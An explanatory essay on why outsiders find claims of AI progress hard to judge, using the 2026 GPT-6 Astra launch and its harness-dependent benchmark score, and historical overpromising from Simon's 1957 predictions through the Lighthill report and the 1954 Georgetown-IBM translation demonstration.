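# Why outsiders struggle to judge claimed progress in AI, and the field's history of overpromising

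## What an outsider is asked to judge

Companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI) make public claims about what their systems can do, how close those systems are to matching general human intelligence, and when they will match it. Their predecessors did the same in the 1950s. Some of the most confident claims failed, while others came true after years of doubt. Outsiders, meaning people who must judge a claim without access to the project's systems, data or staff, have often struggled to tell at the time which claims would come true. Many outsiders are also non-specialists, who lack the training to follow a project's argument even when the project publishes it.

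### One announcement from September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Its tasks are small puzzle games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A system saturates a benchmark when it scores so near the top that the test can no longer separate a good system from a better one.

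A careful reader can learn a fair amount from the post. It gives the model's price and says paying customers will get access within days, so others could soon try it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, vouches in the post for the related claim that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. OpenAI also discloses in a footnote that it ran the test with its own harness, changing two settings "to better match real-world performance". A harness is the software that feeds a model the task and carries information from one step to the next.

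Readers cannot tell from the post how much the harness mattered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Kamradt published the same day, reports the difference. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. At medium effort, the gap was wider, at 38.6% against 98.4%.

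Both figures are correct. The higher one, 99.9%, is a fair guide to the model inside software built to suit it, and the lower one, 62.7%, is the better basis for comparing models from different companies. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case, since 62.7% was itself a record and a harness can't play the games without a model. But OpenAI's table puts 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from its rival Anthropic, and the footnote about the harness covers only Astra. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought the two scores more comparable than the evidence supports. Constantin also reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so even the foundation's page was not final. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by early December, again only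 with the special setup.

The evidence in the rest of the post varies widely in strength. The video clips of Astra at work are a demonstration, which shows a system on material its makers chose, and OpenAI notes that the clips are edited excerpts. Several of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders have to trust the scores the company reports. ARC Prize, by contrast, used a held-out test, whose questions the developer cannot see before the scoring.

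OpenAI also states that each score is the highest from any effort setting. This is a mild and open form of selective reporting, which means making many attempts and publishing only the best results. How much it raises the score varies. In ARC Prize's runs with the adapter, all the settings from medium upwards scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, so picking the best made little difference. With the standard harness, scores at the same settings ranged over 24 points.

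An outsider can also look for the number of attempts behind a reported number of successes. In the summary of *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, OpenAI reports laboratory evidence that its models' designs bound to five target proteins. A reader would next want to know how many targets were tried and how many designs failed.

### Three kinds of claim

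The 99.9% is a capability claim, a statement that a system can do a given thing now. A failure under the stated conditions refutes it, so those conditions, including the required success rate, matter. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the launch, reports that Astra can complete tasks about 12 hours long by itself if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only about 70 minutes long if the required rate is 80%. "It can do a day's work alone" is therefore defensible at a 50% threshold but wrong at 80%. If the company never names the threshold, a critic can't refute the claim by finding failures.

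A forecast is a statement that a system will be able to do a given thing. If it has a date, people can check it when that date comes, provided they can agree on whether the system can do what was forecast. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that when the first date came, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. The company described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI therefore set the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met. Its judgment may well be correct, but an outsider can't independently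 confirm that from the announcement. Calling the goals "plausible" also meant that Altman would not be wrong if OpenAI missed them. A forecast with no date is even harder to refute, because the person who made it can always tell critics to wait longer.

The hardest kind of claim to judge is the path claim, that a project is on its way to some goal. One example is OpenAI's statement in September that it was "making strong progress" towards the 2028 researcher. Another is in TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese report from the same week, in which OpenAI executives put the company 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work people do. Nobody knows how much work AGI will take, so it is unclear what the 80% is a percentage of. A long stall in progress would count against a path claim, and so would missing milestones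 that the project had named beforehand. Good results at the current stage are weaker support than they look, because the remaining work may be harder.

Along with their percentage, the executives forecast an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. Outsiders can't examine a system that stays inside the company, so they would have little way to check the forecast, even though its date makes it look more testable than the percentage.

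### Why AGI claims are harder than most

OpenAI's written announcement does not claim that the company has reached AGI. Greg Brockman, its president, made that claim at a press briefing, which he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this reply from the news site The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

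No agreed definition or test of AGI exists, so it is difficult to say what would show Brockman to be wrong. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) cites alongside the launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Huxiu adds Google DeepMind's profile of cognitive abilities and Anthropic's standard based on speeding up research. A system that could do most paid office work, but needed vastly more practice than a person to learn each job, would pass OpenAI's test and fail ARC Prize's.

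The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has also changed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or repairing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed it to tasks at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, who argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. But in the same article Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pursued AGI before companies took up the term, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, which today's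 models do not.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tried to use tests to assess Brockman's claim about Astra and the statement by Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, that "AGI has arrived". Neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so the society collected tests that researchers have proposed. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, to a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence. Nobody had run several of these tests on Astra, and ARC Prize cautions that a full score on its own benchmark is not proof of AGI. The society also noted that a proof OpenAI disclosed within days of the launch could easily be mistaken for Astra's work. The proof was for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid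 flow. A stronger unreleased model had produced it, and Astra had only put it into checkable form, so it is evidence about OpenAI's progress but provides little evidence about the product Brockman was describing.

OpenAI's own definition at least refers to something measurable, and the company has a relevant benchmark of professional work, GDPval. In an October 2026 article on Astra's two scores, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the model, which leaves open whether it meets the company's standard.

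Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the people using the term. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They have a point about incentives, because anyone free to pick the definition afterwards can always claim success. But definitions can also be changed to deny success. Musser recounts that the field used to respond to each advance, in chess and then in Go, by changing the standard so that machines still fell short. Huxiu argues that the continuing dispute shows AGI has not arrived, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would have ended it. This seems mistaken, since people with incompatible definitions would keep disagreeing whatever the system could do.

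### Three difficulties

The first difficulty is technical depth. When two experts disagree and both sound sure, an outsider lacks the knowledge to tell who is right, and a third opinion helps only if the outsider has some way of choosing whom to ask. One such dispute is over whether a model should keep its internal reasoning between moves in a puzzle game, a choice that changed the score by 37 points.

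Outsiders also lack public information, and what a company does disclose can be accurate and still leave out flaws. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote on the day of Astra's release that it looked impressive, and he cited other people's reports for the view that it was a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also complained that little was public about how the system works, that nobody knew how robust its abilities were, and that enthusiasts had got an early look while sceptics had not.

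The third difficulty is the field's record of failed promises, which gives outsiders good reason to doubt a new claim even though it may be true. Unmet promises have led to AI winters, periods in which funding and interest fall. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces one partly to 1987, when a benchmark from the Pentagon's research agency showed that the leading AI systems for speech did no better than simple statistics. Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the years that followed, people who talked of building thinking machines were regarded as cranks.

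As of December 2026, AI systems operate ordinary office and engineering software by themselves, design proteins that bind their targets in the laboratory, and prove new mathematics. One of them, Astra, improved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers in which one term had not changed for more than 80 years. Many claims that careful people once doubted have come true, so an outsider can no longer safely dismiss a new claim by saying "they always say that", if that was ever safe.

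### Who the outsiders are, and what they stand to lose

Investors can lose money by trusting claims of AI progress too much and paying for profits that never come, or by trusting them too little and missing the gains or keeping their savings in businesses that AI is about to undercut. According to Musser, the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment.

Journalists lose their readers' trust if they repeat a sales pitch, and miss the story if they dismiss a real advance. They often have to decide quickly. OpenAI, for example, gave Franzen its launch materials in advance and held a private briefing on the morning of the release, before most people could try the model.

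Legislators risk passing a law for machines that do not exist, or having no law when the machines do exist. They may well be relying on the same blog post as the public. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) describes the American review of new models before release as voluntary, with no power to clear or block them, and finds no such check in Europe.

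Donors to research and charity face a problem similar to the investor's. They may fund a breakthrough that was never close, or decline to fund work on a real danger because it sounded like science fiction. Patients have the most to lose from a single mistake, and they can't spread the risk as an investor can. They may take the wrong treatment because they trusted a poor system, or miss a diagnosis because they refused a good one.

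Voters decide which of these worries governments act on. They mostly hear the claims from the journalists and legislators described above, so they pick up those people's errors and add their own. A voter who believes too much may support public spending on the basis of a promise, or give up on a trade that machines were not about to take over. A voter who believes too little may still think the important decisions are hypothetical when they are being made.

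## The founders' predictions, 1957 to 1973

Much of AI's reputation for overpromising rests on forecasts its founders made between 1957 and 1970. The most famous come from a banquet speech Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner on some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually leads to a solution without searching every possibility.

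### Simon's four predictions

Simon expected all four predictions to come true within ten years, by late 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them along with much of the speech.

The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. This essentially came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match.

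Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. This happened either about 29 or almost 60 years late, depending on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but the result mattered mainly to specialists. By 2026 AI systems were proving clearly important theorems.

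The third prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It is impossible to say when or whether this came true, because Simon named no critics and set no threshold. In the same speech, he mentioned that a competent judge had found the music of the ILLIAC computer in Illinois "aesthetically interesting". Depending on the standard used, the prediction could be judged nearly fulfilled when he made it or still unfulfilled today.

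The last prediction, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein give in full, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychologists did start to describe the mind as processing information, as Simon had hoped, but most of their theories are neither programs nor statements about programs.

Simon also made a broader forecast, with no deadline, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. His evidence was a handful of programs. One program told the letter A from the letter O, another designed small electric motors, another played decent checkers, and one that he had written with Newell and Clifford Shaw found proofs in logic. He himself warned that successful examples were "still very few". A listener with no training could have noticed that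 the forecast went far beyond these examples.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, criticized the speech heavily. The journal that published it also printed a sardonic *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the first prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Knowing chess was more useful here than knowing about computers would have been.

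Simon never retracted his predictions. In an email exchange with Rapaport about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called all four of his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible if the direction of change is what matters. But a forecast that was thirty years off was useless to anyone who had to decide in 1957 whether to fund a laboratory or retrain for another job.

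### Good, Minsky and the perceptron

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, was more careful about uncertainty, but his forecasts were no more accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced them to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years. He expected such a machine to design a better one and so set off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970, eight years later, he had pushed the date back 16 years, to about 1994, give or take ten years. An outsider could have noticed this delay by comparing the two forecasts, without understanding the reasons for either.

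Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. The word "may" makes that prediction nearly impossible to refute. In 1967 he made a firmer one, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

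In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a machine called the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had designed it as a network of simulated nerve cells that adjusted its connections in response to examples. In the demonstration behind the story, after about fifty tries, a computer had learned only to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

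The article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. Machines can now do all of this using neural networks descended from Rosenblatt's design, but the field nearly abandoned the idea first. In 1969, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple versions of these networks could not do. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. The proofs were sound but covered only the simple versions, so taking them as the end of neural networks was as large a mistake as believing the Navy's predictions.

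### What the famous quotations meant

Muehlhauser did his study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know how much past failures should count against new forecasts. He concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real, but that people often exaggerate it. Most early publications in the field give no timetable. Of the 65 published forecasts in the collection he examined, only five came from the first AI scientists before 1971.

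People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon immediately went on to discuss which jobs people would keep. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work it is relatively best at, even if the other is better at everything. He expected people to keep working in rough physical surroundings, in face-to-face services and on some kinds of non-routine problem. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

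This reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do every job, so the passage qualifies Simon's economic forecast but not his technical one. In Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another of Simon's statements from 1960 that is hard to read as modest. Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations".

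Muehlhauser's case against the other famous quotation is much stronger. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated anything for him and many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get along a straight corridor.

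Minsky later said that his view at the time had been "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981, so his memory isn't conclusive either. What Minsky had published three years before the article is better evidence. He wrote "within a generation", which is optimistic but much longer than three to eight years. Readers of Life could not check the quotation, and people still cite it as proof of what the experts believed.

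A survey from 1972 gives a better picture of expert opinion. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Estimate in 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
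| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add to 101% because of rounding. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022 without such a system, so a majority of the experts were too optimistic, but the largest single group was not. The survey had no question about how confident they were. It also came after several years of disappointments, so it can't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

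### Dreyfus's critique and the replies

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the most substantial early critique. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that mostly served the US Air Force, hired him through his brother Stuart to assess the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) traced the field's confidence to programmers' quick success in getting computers to perform simple intelligent tasks, and to their belief that harder tasks differed from these only in complexity. If that belief was wrong, early success was a poor guide to how much further the same methods would go, so he was in effect attacking the field's path claim.

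Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that the programs of the time did not. They keep much in the background of their attention, as when a chess player senses that one side of the board matters before counting out any moves. They tell the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones, and they cope with ambiguity without removing it first. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that only two, rote association and simple formal problems such as easy games, could be programmed, because they didn't require these abilities. In his view, significant progress on complex games, ordinary language and everyday problems would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing model was the brain.

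AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus, and those who replied were scornful. Newell and Simon attacked the report vigorously. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) mocked a later argument in which Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. A chapter titled "Liars?" in Papert's draft discussed whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties, which suggests how personal the dispute had become. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess. The defeat was embarrassing because he had been dismissive of chess programs, but a win over one weak player had little bearing on whether those methods would lead to general intelligence.

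Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also thought Dreyfus's opponents had often misrepresented him. As Dreyfus had predicted, programs built from explicit rules failed to extend from toy problems to ordinary ones.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion at chess, a game Dreyfus had said was out of reach for such machines. Today's language models also run on digital chips, and they handle ambiguity and context well. They work quite differently from the programs he criticised, so he was right that the field needed a new approach, but it didn't need a new kind of computer.

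### Whom a careful layperson could have believed

Muehlhauser tried to estimate how he would have judged AI's prospects at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have become a sceptic, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's report. These are guesses made with hindsight. He also admits that he might never have opened the report, because a philosopher's critique of prestigious computer scientists would not have sounded promising.

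Better evidence comes from people who were unconvinced at the time. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and later chaired the review that halted most American funding for machine translation, told a panel in 1961 that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce answered point by point and did not change his mind. Minsky then offered some bets on what an IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, would eventually be able to do. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?", a question that required no scientific training.

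The same panel heard from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who probably had a higher reputation than Simon or Minsky. He said that attempts to simulate thought had met only "qualified success", and that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single part has an easily described job. This describes a neural network fairly well. In 1963 he added that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. So an outsider who went by scientific reputation alone, and asked more than one expert, could have been roughly right.

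Far more laypeople read Life than the proceedings of MIT panels, though. Siding with every sceptic would not have been safe, either. The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI in 1961 that relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns what formal systems of mathematics cannot prove. He never explained why the theorem would rule out an intelligent machine but not an intelligent brain. A layperson who distrusted all excited talk about computers would also have been wrong about most of the industry. Haigh notes that engineers eventually surpassed predictions from the same era about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, which had also sounded inflated.

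A careful layperson could therefore have learned that the experts disagreed, that the evidence consisted of a few small programs, and that the ten-year deadlines had little support. That was reason enough not to rely on the deadlines, but only a reader who followed the arguments could have told that Dreyfus had found the real weakness and Taube had not.

### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, to survey AI research. The council was receiving more and more applications in the field, and Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. Lighthill had no background in AI and described his report as the view of a lay person after two months' study. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that he charged for 39 days' work. The council printed the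 report with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He found respectable though disappointing progress in both and wanted the work to continue. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to be the bridge between them, and included programs that played chess or stacked simulated blocks. He thought Category B had largely failed, and without that bridge he doubted that AI was a single field.

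His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* options at each of *r* steps, it has *n*<sup>*r*</sup> paths to search. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion paths, and a faster computer can search only a step or two further. Programs avoided the explosion when programmers gave them detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, as with DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures. Attempts at general problem-solving had always disappointed. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of a good English county club player.

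The best counterexample was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed in English about blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired it but pointed out that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about that one tabletop. He expected combinatorial explosion to make the method unworkable for much wider subjects.

He also compared forecasts with results. Researchers who had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 told him that their hopes were far from fulfilled. Yet in 1972 respected scientists wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale. He rightly doubted them, and correctly predicted that no general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge would arrive in the 20th century. He was less accurate about particular tasks. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of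 reach", but computers were doing it routinely before the century ended. His suggestion that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth did not belong in an assessment of research.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour. If the council stopped paying for it, he argued, categories A and C would run short of ideas and trained people. He considered the failure of the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. That is a fair point about science, but a funding body also has to decide whether to believe the next forecast. Sutherland conceded that Britain had little first-class basic work and was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

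Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but not asked for their views, and had not asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh. Michie compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight, not for its own sake. These were good objections, although Michie had a laboratory to protect and used his reply to ask for the American computer. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, wrote the other two replies and largely agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins thought the main value of AI lay in explaining the human mind, though he had some sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research.

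McCarthy answered from America in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", because his categories left out the study of problem-solving in its own right. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and used heuristics to deal with it. But he conceded that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also acknowledged that inventors of general schemes had published predictions that failed, and he wished they would be more guarded in future. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978, but he lost.

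Accounts differ on how independent Lighthill was, which is a separate question from whether he was right. Agar found that the council had steered him in advance. Haigh goes further, writing that it commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), by the Royal Society's archivist, treats the matter as open but notes the council's worries about the cost of American hardware. An outsider reading the report in 1973 would have seen a distinguished mathematician with no stake in AI, and would not have known that the council had steered him.

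### British funding and the first AI winter

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government ended support in all but two universities. Work continued on a smaller scale, and the next major British effort in AI, part of the Alvey programme, began to take shape only in 1982. Longuet-Higgins left Edinburgh for Sussex in 1974. Lighthill was only partly responsible for the damage at Edinburgh, where the department had been quarrelling over administration and access to computers before he started.

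Historians disagree about whether this was part of a wider AI winter and, if so, when it began. The term dates only from 1984, when senior researchers used it to warn of a coming slump. Some histories start the first winter around 1973, with the Lighthill report and funding cuts by the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, after Congress restricted it to work of direct military use. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook, date a "dose of reality" from 1966, while Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who wrote a history of the field, calls the decade from 1975 a boom.

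Haigh denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. The main American association for AI researchers had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. He suggests that the story of a slump comes from the few elite laboratories that had depended on ARPA, because their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. The membership figures rule out a general departure from the field, but they measure interest rather than funding, so they are compatible with years of tight funding at MIT and Stanford and with real losses in Edinburgh.

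## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

Seven years before the Lighthill report, a committee in Washington reached a similar verdict on machine translation, the use of computers to turn text in one language into another. American agencies had by then spent millions of dollars on it. Much of their enthusiasm came from a public demonstration in January 1954, which was genuine but showed almost nothing about how well a computer would translate ordinary text.

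### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them to an IBM 701. The machine, one of only about a hundred general-purpose computers in existence, printed English translations within seconds. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how the system worked from its builders' accounts.

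Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University, had arranged the project with IBM. He and Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, chose just over 60 sentences to translate. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and about a dozen dealt with general subjects. Garvin also worked out the six grammar rules, and IBM's Peter Sheridan wrote the program. The vocabulary was 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately.

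Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, along with number codes that triggered the rules. Five of the six rules chose between the equivalents or changed the word order, depending on the code attached to a neighbouring word or ending. The sixth copied out the first equivalent. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the program check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* carried a code that selected "angle". The ending also supplied "of", which the program moved in front of the noun.

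That was a sound method for *ugl-*, because the endings distinguish the two Russian nouns. Other codes worked only for the chosen sentences. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the word before it. Garvin coded the name Vladimir to produce "appears", because in one sentence Vladimir appears for work late in the morning, and he coded the Russian for "law" to produce "constitutes". The program would have mistranslated a sentence in which Vladimir constituted something. The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

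Hutchins concludes that the system could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns with a larger dictionary. But the entries for the general sentences, which newspapers liked best, were written specifically for the demonstration. After studying the coding for a few months, the Georgetown researchers abandoned it and started again.

In IBM's press release, Dostert compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first short flights at Kitty Hawk and cautioned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he also forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within three to five years. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, but the demonstration, which used six rules,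 gave no evidence for this.

Most newspapers mentioned the 250 words and six rules, so a careful reader could have seen how small the experiment was, but would have found it much harder to see that Garvin had fitted the dictionary to the sentences. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that statements about politics and law "were submitted" to give the machine "a real workout", which sounds like an unrehearsed test. The New York Times wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

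Some readers did have access to a sceptical expert. MIT had hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the field's prospects, and before the demonstration he had written that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation "seems out of the question in the near future" (Bar-Hillel, 1953). Time's *Translation Trouble* summarised his next article, *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954), for the general public and called the machine translations produced so far "artificial baby talk".

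The government was easier to persuade. Dostert was a friend of Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Hutchins suspects that the demonstration was meant more to raise money than to show what computers could do. Georgetown soon received about $400,000 over three years, mostly from the CIA, and later got much more. The publicity also encouraged other groups in America, Europe and the Soviet Union to start work.

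### The box in the pen

By 1960, Bar-Hillel thought the hope of perfect automatic translation was keeping researchers from building something useful. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he gave the example of a short story in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

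Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play, and that the other language has a different word for each. Any English speaker chooses the enclosure, because a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. The sizes aren't in the story, so the reader has to know them already. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could make this choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

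Most researchers hoped a program could settle such cases by using more of the surrounding words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched the field, thought enough of them would always make the meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" has a different meaning in each.

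Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People work out most of what they know when they need it, rather than storing it. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the inferences that a person would draw in the same situation.

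Bar-Hillel admitted that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence of this kind. But as long as some texts contained one, a service that promised human quality would need a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's output. He wanted researchers to accept this and design partly automated translation.

Bar-Hillel also explained why early success was misleading. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if most of the words are ambiguous. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible translations, only 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, renderings are left, and the job looks almost finished. But Bar-Hillel argued that the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and he called overlooking this the "80% fallacy". If he was right, good results on easy sentences were very weak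 evidence that the field was getting close to full translation.

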